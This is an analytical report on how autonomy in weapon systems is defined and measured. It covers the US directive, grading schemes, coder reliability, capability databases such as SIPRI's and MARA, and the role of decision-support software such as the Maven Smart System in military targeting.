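Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets a threshold instead of a scale. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, the system can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. Autonomous weapons that a person can override form a subcategory called operator-supervised. The 2012 version of the directive said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no practical difference.

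A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. The category includes missiles that lock on after launch, provided crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target. Whether an anti-radiation missile is semi-autonomous can therefore depend on how the crew fires it.

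The classification determines who must approve the weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target only objects, not people.

The directive prohibits nothing, although Lawfare reports that many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it bans certain weapons. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, recalled in War on the Rocks that campaigners seemed to suspect the department of stockpiling killer robots, while many officials thought such weapons were forbidden.

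In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of its model Claude in "fully autonomous weapons", a term the directive does not define. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz complained that nobody knows what people mean by the term. The White House later gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

In July, Just Security argued for keeping the directive's categories but tightening them. One complaint was that the directive leaves unclear how narrowly an operator must define a target group. The glossary partly resolves this by excluding general classes and particular models, but it doesn't cover groups that change after the operator selects them, as with the scattering tank formation.

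Just Security also calls for the update to cover AI that plans operations or proposes targets, because autonomy may come to lie more in a network of machines than in any single weapon. Horowitz and Kahn keep decision-support systems separate. They place such software at an earlier stage, when commanders work out what to attack, and say the weapons that operators then use may or may not be autonomous. If the definition covers only weapons, an army could hand much of its target selection to software without changing its number of autonomous weapons.

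The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No list of these levels exists. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances.

### Definitions built for a purpose

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, November 2026) argues that no single definition is adequate, and that the American one, which the ICRC and Human Rights Watch largely share, is too broad. Read literally, the American definition covers combat dogs and even soldiers, who select and attack targets without further input. It could also cover a chatbot that picks foreign internet users and posts messages to influence them. Yet because it depends on what a weapon "can" do, a strict reading could exclude an autonomous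 weapon while it is broken.

Narrower definitions can exclude too much. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry chose that wording so that it could make the declaration. The ministry has since softened the wording. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the broad definition covers even mundane equipment that armed forces have had for decades. The same arsenal could therefore contain no autonomous weapons or a great many, depending on the definition.

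Lundgren and Wood's base definition covers any machine-based weapon system that, if it works properly, can identify, select and attack targets once activated, without human input at the time. Users then add modules for whatever concerns them. The main modules specify the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, whether the designers meant the weapon to kill, and whether it attacks people or objects. Others cover features such as movement, swarming and electronic warfare. A regulator worried about machines that select and attack people would add "anti-personnel" and name target selection as the autonomous function.

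For measurement, the modules could serve as columns in a spreadsheet, with one row for each weapon. The autonomy column would still need a scale, because the template reads "autonomy of level n" and Lundgren and Wood leave the user to define the levels.

### One munition on every scheme

A hypothetical loitering munition that attacks vehicles has two modes. In its ordinary mode, the operator watches the video and marks one vehicle, and the munition steers itself into that vehicle. In its search mode, the operator enters an area, a period and a target profile, and the munition attacks the first match. If the radio link is working, the operator gets ten seconds' notice and can cancel the attack.

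| Scheme | Ordinary mode | Search mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 1 | Level 6 with a link, 7 to 10 without one |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High for implementation, low for decision selection | High for all four functions |
| Defense Science Board | No grade, but a record of who decides what at each stage | The same kind of record, with target selection moved to the machine |
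| Scharre and Horowitz | Person in the loop for target selection | Person on the loop, or out of it without a link; complexity unchanged |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Little discretion | More discretion |
| US Department of Defense | Autonomous, because the search mode exists | Autonomous |
| British doctrine of 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Lundgren and Wood | Meets the base definition, because the search mode exists | Meets it, with target selection added to the autonomous functions |

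The American and British definitions classify the weapon rather than its use, so each gives one answer for both modes, and the two answers are opposite. Under the directive, a weapon with both modes needs senior review even if crews never switch on the search mode. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article written before the 2023 update, a loitering munition falls outside the definition if it merely waits for the right moment to strike a target that a person designated. Removing the search mode would therefore change this munition from autonomous to semi-autonomous, even if its operators had never used that mode.

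Schemes that grade how a weapon is used measure delegation better, because the grade changes when the operator changes modes. But they require knowing which mode the operator chose, which a technical description doesn't include.

### Whether two coders would agree

A measure is reliable if two trained coders who grade the same weapons separately reach the same results. When one category is rare, the percentage of matching answers can make a scale look more reliable than it is. Suppose two coders sort 100 weapons and each calls ten of them autonomous, but only four weapons are on both lists. They agree on those four and on the 84 that neither listed, or 88% of the weapons. Two coders who each picked ten weapons at random would agree on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible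 agreement above chance. In this example, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing.

The schemes are ambiguous enough to allow such results. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether "select" in the American definition means "detect" or "select". The 2023 glossary defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", but it also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets", so a coder has to decide when a potential target becomes a target.

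Two coders reading the same product sheet could reasonably grade a real weapon differently. In ChinaTalk, Horowitz described Ukrainian weapons that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, perhaps using a library of permitted targets. This is terminal guidance if the weapon stays with the vehicle its pilot chose, but the weapon is selecting targets if it may switch to another vehicle in the library.

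In June 2025, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb. Coders would disagree about how autonomous the drones were even if they agreed on the facts. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while each drone had software that could identify and prioritise targets. Choosing a specific group is enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous under the directive, but the drones may have selected some of their own targets under a definition that requires a person to choose the particular aircraft.

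Stricter wordings produce further disagreement. *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, describes autonomous platforms as able to evaluate conditions and adapt to changing circumstances. A coder might therefore exclude the imaginary munition, because it only compares camera images with a fixed profile. Coders would probably agree most often on whether a person was in, on or out of the loop, if they knew the task, the mode and the state of the link.

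### Unequal steps and hidden tasks

The ten levels are ordered but not evenly spaced. Moving from 5 to 6 removes the need for approval, while moving from 8 to 9 changes only who decides whether to send a report. At level 6, Sheridan and Verplank required "plenty of time" to stop the action, whereas the 2000 version allows a "restricted time" for a veto. Under the later wording, a two-second warning and a ten-minute warning could receive the same grade.

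Average autonomy levels are misleading. If one army carries out every strike at level 5, and another carries out half at level 1 and half at level 9, both average 5. Yet a person approves every target in the first army, while machines select the targets of half the strikes in the second without human approval. The share of strikes at level 6 or above shows this difference, at 0% for the first army and 50% for the second, and relies only on the order of the levels.

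Averaging across functions causes a different error. A well-equipped drone whose pilot picks every target might score 9 for acquisition, 9 for analysis, 1 for decision selection and 9 for implementation, an average of 7. A landmine might score 1, 1, 10 and 10, an average of 5.5. The drone gets the higher autonomy score even though a person chooses its targets, while the mine detonates without a human decision. Studies of target selection should therefore report the decision-selection grade separately.

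Even the separate grades omit how much discretion the machine has, which Horowitz and Kahn want to grade. One munition might have ten minutes to find one type of missile launcher within a square kilometre, and another might have six hours to find any vehicle in a district. Without a link to an operator, both belong in the same range of the ten levels, although the second clearly has more discretion. It would be natural to measure discretion by the search area in square kilometres, the search time in hours and the number of object types in the target profile.

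### Why policy still needs a line

Defenders of thresholds can reply that the Pentagon needs a yes-or-no answer, not a position on a spectrum, when it decides whether a new weapon goes to three senior officials for review. Lawfare presents the directive as this kind of rule, one about when a weapon needs additional scrutiny. Such a rule requires only reasonable agreement about weapons near the threshold, not equal steps along a scale, and erring on the side of caution adds some paperwork.

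The treatment of weapons with two modes makes sense because reviewers assess a weapon before it enters service, when it has no record of use, so they have to consider everything its designers intend it to do. Lundgren and Wood likewise accept a broad definition for fundamental rules that should apply to every autonomous weapon. A broad definition can still set the threshold in the wrong place. Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2015 that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because it misses what further autonomy would change.

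For these reasons the line is useful for policy, but it is a poor measure of change. An army's operators could go from studying each target for several minutes to approving hundreds a day, and all of its weapons would still be classed as semi-autonomous. The army could also widen an autonomous munition's search area from one square kilometre to a hundred without changing the munition's classification. A threshold also gives manufacturers a reason to design weapons that fall just below it, so the number classed as autonomous might stay low partly for that reason.

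## Databases that code what weapons can do

Several research groups have applied grading schemes to collections of weapons, usually in a table with a row for each type of weapon and a column for each capability. These datasets can show how many types of weapon can select targets by themselves and which countries own them. The results depend on which weapons the researchers included and what they accepted as evidence.

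### SIPRI's map of 381 systems

The largest of these datasets comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) counted 381 military systems as of April 2017, of which 175 were armed, 195 unarmed and 11 of uncertain status. It concentrated on twelve large arms producers, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. It included unarmed robots partly because armed forces might later arm them.

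SIPRI recorded autonomous functions in five areas, and a system could have functions in more than one. Mobility, such as following a route or landing without a pilot, was the most common, with 277 systems. Targeting came next with 154. SIPRI also recorded 56 systems that could process intelligence, for example by detecting intruders; 55 that could work with other machines or with troops; and 42 that could manage their own condition, for example by diagnosing faults or recharging.

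The 154 systems with autonomous targeting functions did not all attack by themselves:

| What the system could do | Number |
|---|---|
| Attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Advise an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Advise an operator, and possibly also attack by itself | 31 |
| Find targets for others (unarmed, or uncertain in one case) | 24 |

Of the 175 armed systems, 49 (28%) could attack by themselves, not counting the 31 unclear cases, which are mostly air defence systems. If all 31 could too, the total would be 80 (46%). Better public information about these systems could therefore raise the count without any military delegating anything more.

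SIPRI found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems, and 63 of them had more than one type. These systems mostly use simple rules. Phalanx, a gun that protects warships, fires at an approaching object if it is on course to hit the defended point and its speed is within a set range. Depending on the system and its mode, an operator either approves each launch or supervises and can stop it.

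Weapons that look for people were much rarer. SIPRI found three models of robotic sentry gun, made in Israel and South Korea, and the reported foreign users were Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It also found nine loitering weapons designed to attack autonomously. Developers had cancelled five of them, and the four in operation were all Israeli: the Harpy, its successors the Harop and Harpy NG, and the Orbiter 1K. Technical problems, cost and controversy over autonomous targeting all contributed to the cancellations. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

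The database shows that by 2017 many countries had weapons that could automatically attack missiles and aircraft, while very few had weapons that could automatically attack people. Capability databases are well suited to this kind of finding. The database also gives dates, which help researchers trace the technology's history. For instance, the oldest automatic system for protecting armoured vehicles dates from 1978, and the oldest of the three sentry guns from 2006.

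### Types, units and modes

Each row describes a type of weapon, regardless of how many were built, so the number of rows can differ greatly from the number of weapons in service. Vehicle-protection systems, for example, shoot at rockets and missiles that are about to hit a tank. All 17 models in the dataset can detect, select and attack these targets without an operator, because a person would react too slowly. But only seven models were in use, and that count doesn't show how many tanks carried them. Of the rest, three were still in development, six had never had a buyer or user, and one had been retired from service.

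Of all 381 systems in the dataset, 131 were still in development and 11 had been cancelled. SIPRI's category of completed systems also includes some that armed forces had retired or never acquired. Counting every row as a fielded weapon therefore overstates how much equipment was available, which is a separate question from how soldiers used it.

The manufacturer DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, to detect people, warn them and shoot without an operator. Prospective customers feared mistakes, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password and fire manually. According to the company, all the users at the time had chosen that mode. A capability database correctly records that the gun can attack by itself, even though its users had left the decision to fire to a person.

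SIPRI's appendix lists all three sentry guns under autonomous engagement, but its main text reports that two of them can only alert an operator, who then takes control. The discrepancy affects only two rows, but they cover two of the three weapons in the dataset that look for human targets.

A database's count also depends on which weapons it includes. SIPRI left out guided munitions because mapping them would have been a study in itself, and because most attack targets that people have already assigned. But some select targets much as the Harpy does. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search a designated area for armoured vehicles and attack those that match its target profile. SIPRI describes it in the text but doesn't count it among the 49 systems. If an army replaced its Harpys with Brimstones, SIPRI's count of its autonomous weapons would fall, even though machines would still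 be selecting targets.

SIPRI also excluded loitering weapons that stay in the air for less than 30 minutes, which removed the small American Switchblade. That rule makes the category easier to define, but time in the air doesn't determine whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

### Roff's yes-or-no coding

Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, compiled a dataset that covers many guided munitions. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, explains that the ICRC had asked for more data on existing weapons because diplomats at UN talks kept referring to the same two or three. Roff looked at the five largest arms exporters (Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany) and included weapons that their main manufacturers had made and their own forces had deployed. She identified 284 systems.

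Roff coded whether each system had each of about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing, and grouped these into three indices. Self-mobility covers a system's ability to move by itself, self-direction concerns target identification, and self-determination covers setting goals, planning and communicating. Most "smart" weapons had high self-mobility and self-direction, but few, if any, had self-determination.

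Yes-or-no questions are easier to answer consistently than questions on a ten-point scale, and keeping three indices prevents good navigation from hiding poor targeting, as it could in an average across functions. But high self-direction doesn't mean that a machine selects the target. A missile may need good target identification just to stay on the tank its pilot chose. Yes-or-no coding also misses improvement. If a weapon's software goes from recognising one type of vehicle to fifty, the answer for target identification remains yes, although the machine may now have far more to choose from.

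Roff's sample covers five countries, but not Israel or South Korea. All four operational loitering weapons that SIPRI classed as autonomous came from Israel, and the three sentry guns in SIPRI's dataset came from Israel and South Korea. Combining the datasets would fill some of the gaps in each, but a researcher would first have to remove duplicates and reconcile the definitions.

Roff concluded that the trend in newer systems had more to do with communication and target identification than with hardware, and that militaries wanted to give machines more tasks and vaguer ones. These findings come closer to showing a change in delegation than a count of weapons could. But the evidence comes from the systems' design, and a commander may still give precise orders to a machine that can accept vague ones.

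### Fourteen ratings in one score

*First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues, 2015) goes further and gives each weapon a single score. The group, from four German research institutions, wanted to help governments decide when a weapon is too risky to field. They defined risk as a combination of weak human control and military power, so the score was not meant to measure delegation alone.

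MARA rates 14 characteristics, called vectors, from 1 to 10. The table gives the published ratings for the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that people pilot remotely.

| Group | Reaper's ratings | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Range 7, operating time 4, speed 6 | 17 |
| Armament | Weapon range 4, kill radius 6, number of attacks before rearming 3 | 13 |
| Human relevance | Lack of human control 2 | 2 |
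| Information processing | Sensor coverage 5, kinds of sensor 4, interaction with surroundings 3, mission tasking 2 | 14 |
| Exposure to hacking | Reach of communication link 10, spread of its signal 4, weakness of encryption 5 | 19 |
| Total | | 65 |

The scale for human control runs from 1, for a piloted machine, to 10, for a machine under no human control. At 7, the machine recognises, chooses and prioritises targets, but a person carries out the attack. At 8, the machine attacks unless a person vetoes it. Mission tasking measures how abstract an order the machine can follow. A machine that cannot tell targets apart scores 1, and one that needs a person to mark each target scores 2.

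The formula adds all 14 ratings and then counts three of them again to give autonomy more weight:

MARA = sum of all 14 ratings + n × (lack of human control + interaction with surroundings + mission tasking)

Dickow and colleagues suggest setting n to 1, which gives the Reaper a score of 65 + 1 × (2 + 3 + 2) = 72. The maximum possible score is 14 × 10 + 3 × 10 = 170, so the Reaper scores 42.35% of the maximum. They propose looking more closely at any weapon that reaches 50%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary and meant to start a discussion.

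The next table shows the scores of all 11 systems recalculated with n set to 1, 2 and 3. Ranks are in brackets. UCLASS is an imagined autonomous successor to a US Navy drone programme, the robot insects are hypothetical, and Guardium is an Israeli ground vehicle.

| System | Lack of human control | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS | 8 | 107 (1) | 127 (1) | 147 (2) |
| Robot insect swarm | 9 | 101 (2) | 126 (2) | 151 (1) |
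| Single robot insect | 9 | 90 (3) | 113 (3) | 136 (3) |
| Eurofighter, with a pilot on board | 1 | 83 (4) | 90 (6) | 97 (6) |
| Swarm of armed boats | 8 | 81 (5) | 98 (4) | 115 (4) |
| Harpy | 9 | 80 (6) | 95 (5) | 110 (5) |
| Reaper | 2 | 72 (7) | 79 (8) | 86 (10) |
| Guardium | 3 | 70 (8) | 80 (7) | 90 (7) |
| Single armed boat | 4 | 66 (9) | 77 (9) | 88 (8) |
| Phalanx | 9 | 61 (10) | 74 (10) | 87 (9) |
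| Anti-personnel mine | 10 | 42 (11) | 54 (11) | 66 (11) |

The Reaper drops from seventh to tenth as the weight on autonomy increases. The boat swarm reaches exactly 50% at n = 3 (115 out of 230), so the change in the formula alone would make it require a closer look. The landmine stays last, although it has the worst possible rating for human control, and would not match the Reaper until n = 7.

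Exposure to hacking accounts for 19 of the 30 points between the Reaper and the mine at n = 1. The mine gets no points for it because it has no communication link. Treating a link as a risk makes sense, because an enemy might take it over, but the link also lets a pilot control the drone. In a measure of delegation, those points would wrongly raise the drone's score for having a link that allows human control.

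The ranking also depends on how many points each step adds. At n = 1, letting the machine attack unless a person vetoes it, instead of requiring a person to attack, adds two points, as does increasing a vehicle's speed from 60 to 300 km/h. If the step from 7 to 8 in human control added five points instead of one, and the higher ratings moved up accordingly, the boat swarm would score 89 and the Harpy 88, and both would overtake the Eurofighter, which scores 83.

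Dickow and colleagues consider their ranking plausible because it matches the general impression of how technically sophisticated these systems are. That is a poor test for a measure of delegation, because a landmine is crude but detonates without a human deciding that it should. The column for human control measures delegation better on its own, with the mine at the top and the Eurofighter at the bottom.

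Dickow and colleagues acknowledge that their data are weak. Many ratings are estimates, and they invite others to enter better ones. A single judgement can change a system's rank. Guardium's manufacturer advertised it as a "fully-autonomous unmanned ground vehicle for complex combat missions", but Dickow and colleagues assumed that people still controlled its weapons and rated its lack of human control at 3. A coder who believed the advertisement and chose 9 would raise Guardium's score from 70 to 82 and its rank from eighth to fifth.

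### Conflicting evidence on loitering munitions

The later *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) covers 24 loitering munitions from around the world, without giving them total scores. Three attack radars, eight attack armoured vehicles and 13 are mainly for use against people. Each entry describes the munition's users, range, sensors, targets and development, then discusses its autonomous functions and the human role in targeting. Written entries are harder to count than ratings, but they let the researchers record doubts and disagreements between sources.

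The entry for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang shows why this is useful. Analysts describe the weapon as "fire-and-forget", but Watts and Bode write only that it can "possibly" find and attack radars without direct human supervision. A yes-or-no dataset would have to code that as yes, no or blank. The entry also includes a planned production figure of 104 munitions, which is rare. According to one passage, all 104 were expected to be delivered by 2025, but according to another, the weapon was expected to enter service sometime after 2025.

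Watts and Bode give three warnings about their data. They had neither used the weapons nor watched them being tested, so they relied on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries, news reports, earlier databases and social media. People also use the word "autonomy" differently and for political purposes, which makes public descriptions vague or contradictory. The rules of engagement are uncertain too, so they could not tell whether armed forces had fielded any autonomous functions a munition might have.

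The Harpy appears in three of the datasets, which makes it possible to compare them.

| | MARA, 2015 | SIPRI, 2017 | Watts and Bode, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 500 km | Not in its table | 200 km |
| Operating time | 10 to 60 minutes | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Number of user countries | Not coded | 6 | 5 |
| Human role after launch | A person can only abort the whole mission | None, it operates in complete autonomy | It can attack "without immediate operator supervision" |

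The figures for operating time differ most. SIPRI gives nine hours for the newer Harpy NG, so the catalogue's figure, which comes from the manufacturer's website, may be for that version. Using either two or nine hours in MARA would raise the Harpy's operating-time rating from 3 to 4 and its total from 80 to 81, level with the boat swarm. The datasets agree much more closely about the capability that matters most for delegation, the Harpy's ability to find and attack a radar without a person choosing it.

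This agreement is encouraging, but the Harpy is unusually easy to code because its manufacturer advertises it as fully autonomous and it searches for one kind of signal. Agreement between datasets is also weaker evidence if they took their information from the same brochure. SIPRI tried to find at least three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of its information, but three news reports may all repeat one press release.

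### Newer databases and a proposal to code capabilities

Some of these datasets are more out of date than others. MARA's ratings date from December 2015, Roff's results from 2016 and SIPRI's counts from April 2017, while the loitering munitions catalogue is a first version from April 2023. SIPRI reported that machine learning for target recognition was still restricted to experimental research. Ukrainian forces now use many AI and computer-vision systems, so SIPRI's dataset is better as a baseline than as evidence about the present.

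Campaigners have done more recent monitoring. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) refers to the institute's database of autonomous weapons in development or on sale, and names manufacturers in the United States, China, Turkey, Israel and Russia. A continuously updated list can include new products sooner, but it doesn't settle disagreements about what those products do, such as the one over STM's Kargu-2.

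Stop Killer Robots has had its own monitoring team since 2021. The team follows both existing weapons and those that developers have announced (*Research and monitoring*). *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes ten newer weapons chosen to show a variety of capabilities, uses and countries of origin. The report, which Stop Killer Robots also distributes, contrasts older weapons, mostly defensive and often fixed in place, with newer ones that can cover larger areas for longer and may have more complex target profiles. Because the examples were chosen for variety, they can show that this change is possible but not how common it is.

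A more fundamental revision would be to stop using whole weapons as the unit of analysis. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argue that autonomous weapons are not a class in the way chemical weapons are, because engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon. Some of these functions, such as route planning, rarely cause concern, while others, such as using facial recognition to find people to attack, do. A focus on autonomous weapons can also miss decision-support software that leads to more civilian deaths even though people remain in charge.

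One proposal is to build two linked databases. The first would be public, with an entry for each capability that gives a technical description, its intended uses, its programming methods and its known risks. Developers would keep the second, which would hold a more detailed record of each military system. Each record would have the same four fields, plus the system's internal components, its external connections, and the risks and responsibilities at five stages: design, purchase, testing, training and deployment.

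For example, the public entry for facial recognition would distinguish between recognising one particular person, picking out a known person in a crowd, and selecting everyone with a certain feature, such as glasses. A simpler dataset could code all three as "yes" for target identification. The last gives a machine much more choice, because the operator describes a group and the machine finds its members. The record for an individual system would add whether a person checks each match and how facial recognition works with the system's other functions, such as navigation.

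The approach would reduce arguments about whether an entire weapon counts as "autonomous", and researchers could add a new capability without redefining a category. But so far it is a proposal, with facial recognition as a worked example and no set of coded weapons. A public list of capabilities would not show which countries had them, and Conn and colleagues expect most of the records for individual systems to stay confidential. Those records also have no field for how many units are in service or how often soldiers use a function in an attack.

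## Which steps of the targeting process machines perform

Weapon databases cover only the last part of an attack. By the time a crew loads a missile, other people have usually found the target, identified it, judged whether attacking it is lawful and ranked it against other targets. Several armed forces now use software for some of this work, and the weapon used in the strike may have no autonomy.

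The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target to assessing the strike. It has a planned form and a rapid form.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, SIPRI, 2025) condenses American, NATO and Australian doctrine into four phases. In the first, commanders set the goals. In the second, staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack. Forces carry out the mission in the third phase and assess its effect in the fourth.

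Suppose a commander wants to stop supplies crossing a river. Analysts propose a bridge as the target, confirm who uses it and check it against a list of protected sites. Planners choose a weapon and an aim point and estimate the harm to civilians. A legal adviser comments, and the commander approves the target. Aircrew attack it, perhaps days later, and analysts study new images to see whether trucks can still cross. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says planning a day's air sorties this way traditionally takes 72 hours.

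Dynamic targeting deals with targets that nobody had planned to attack at that moment, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. US forces divide the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Somebody finds the launcher in a drone's video, and staff fix it by working out its exact position. They track it by keeping a sensor on it as it moves. In the "target" step they weigh its value, match it to an available weapon and get permission to attack. They engage it by firing, then assess the attack by checking the result. Soldiers and journalists often call this sequence the kill chain.

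Target selection spans several steps, despite the name of the fourth. It begins when a person or machine picks one vehicle out of many in the video, and it ends when a commander approves the attack. A machine can therefore influence the selection long before anybody asks for permission to fire.

### A decision spread over many people

Blanchard and Bruun describe a decision to use force as a series of interdependent decisions made by people in different parts of a defence organisation. They draw on Merel Ekelhof's research into how armed forces apply the law when they choose targets. The phases of targeting can repeat, overlap or run backwards, as when the bridge goes back to the planners for a second attack after a damage assessment.

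A pilot who bombs a bridge may know little more about it than its coordinates. An analyst proposed the target days earlier, and a commander approved it. If software took over the analyst's job, the pilot's job would stay the same, and an observer in the cockpit would notice no change. The commander would still make the last human choice, but would be approving a machine's proposal instead of an analyst's.

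Blanchard and Bruun point out that people may have to decide on general types of target even earlier, while engineers are still designing decision-support software, as they do for autonomous weapons.

With so many people involved, someone at one stage may catch a mistake made at another. But everyone may assume that somebody else has checked. The number of people in the process is therefore a weak guide to how much human judgement went into a target.

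### Where autonomous weapons and decision support fit

Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems that use AI. The table summarises where each can act in the four phases.

| Phase | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | No role | Mostly an aspiration, though wargaming software may have an indirect influence |
| Choosing targets and means | No role | Proposes and ranks targets, suggests munitions, helps estimate civilian harm |
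| Carrying out the mission | Identifies, selects and attacks targets | Helps locate and track targets, compares courses of action |
| Assessing the result | No role | Helps assess damage |

In the second phase, software can compare a person's habits with those of known suspects and propose that person as a target if the habits match. Israel's Lavender system reportedly proposed suspected militants in Gaza as targets. Another Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly works in the third phase, using phone locations to alert operators when someone already on a target list reaches a particular place. It affects where and when an attack happens, but other people or programs have already chosen whom to attack.

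A false identification by an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack unless something stops it, whereas one by decision-support software causes harm only if a person acts on it.

Counting the phases in which a machine acts would not measure delegation. A landmine acts only in the third phase, yet it determines who dies. People might use a digital map from the second phase to the fourth and still make every choice themselves.

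Blanchard and Bruun add that changing a system's mode can change its category. The American Patriot air defence system works as decision support in manual mode, when an operator decides whether to fire, but attacks by itself in "auto-fire" mode. They suggest that policy debates focus on how the division of tasks changes over the targeting cycle instead of sorting systems into fixed categories.

### The Maven Smart System, step by step

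The best-documented decision-support system for targeting is the American Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. The software company Palantir is its main contractor.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) quotes a Bloomberg account of an exercise by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, and soldiers confirmed it. The system then instructed a rocket launcher to fire, and a rocket destroyed the tank. If the program had sent the instruction without waiting for the soldiers, the software and launcher would together have formed an autonomous weapon.

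Today's version of Maven handles far more data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and that the number has since grown. The sources include drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. A CSIS researcher told Al-Monitor (2026) that the system is "essentially an overlay" that combines this material with information about where troops are.

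The next table follows the six steps of dynamic targeting.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Scans images and video and draws yellow boxes around possible targets | Reviews and validates the labels |
| Fix | Puts data from many sensors on one map with coordinates | Selects the object on the map |
| Track | Follows objects of interest | Unclear from public accounts |
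| Target | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could attack | Compares the options and picks one |
| Engage | Passes the order to the firing unit | Orders the strike |
| Assess | Reviews damage reports and drafts new target lists | Watches the result and examines the damage |

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user picks a target that the software has detected, then compares the available units by distance, fuel and time to strike. CSIS describes a single interface for these steps, which lets the user go from detection to a strike order without changing systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff previously needed eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

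In late 2024, Palantir began to add large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to the system by connecting it to Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Maven, describes a narrower role in the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). She says the language models sped up the steps that lead to a decision but did not find targets through computer vision.

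The accounts may be compatible. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. A language model could therefore list 1,000 targets that other software, or an analyst years earlier, had found. Ranking may matter as much as detection for measuring delegation, because a commander may never see a target near the bottom of a long list.

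### Can Maven do four of the six steps?

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) does not claim that Maven can perform four of the six steps in the kill chain, although it is cited online for that claim. Probasco watched one event in Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, and interviewed soldiers and contractors involved. The study lists seven activities that the soldiers practise, or six if finding and identifying count as one: finding potential targets, identifying them, locating them, filtering out those they may not lawfully attack, prioritising the rest, assigning them to firing units and firing. Assessment is not on the list, although the software can store damage reports.

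The number of targeting steps Maven performs depends on what "perform" means. Maven helps with all six steps, from find to assess, so the count is six if helping is enough. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes a similar range of tasks for the platform's AI tools, from spotting objects to estimating civilian harm and assessing strikes, and notes that the degree of automation varies between tasks. If performing a step means completing it without human involvement, public descriptions don't establish that Maven performs any of them. A definition between these two could give a count of four.

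None of these totals would measure delegation, because drawing up a short list involves a great deal of choice about targets and passing an order to a launcher involves none. For example, software might scan images of 20,000 vehicles, mark 500 as possible launchers and rank them. Officers might then examine the first 100 and approve 80. The records would show 80 human approvals and 20 rejections, but they might not show that the software had ruled out 19,500 vehicles or that nobody had looked at the other 400 it marked.

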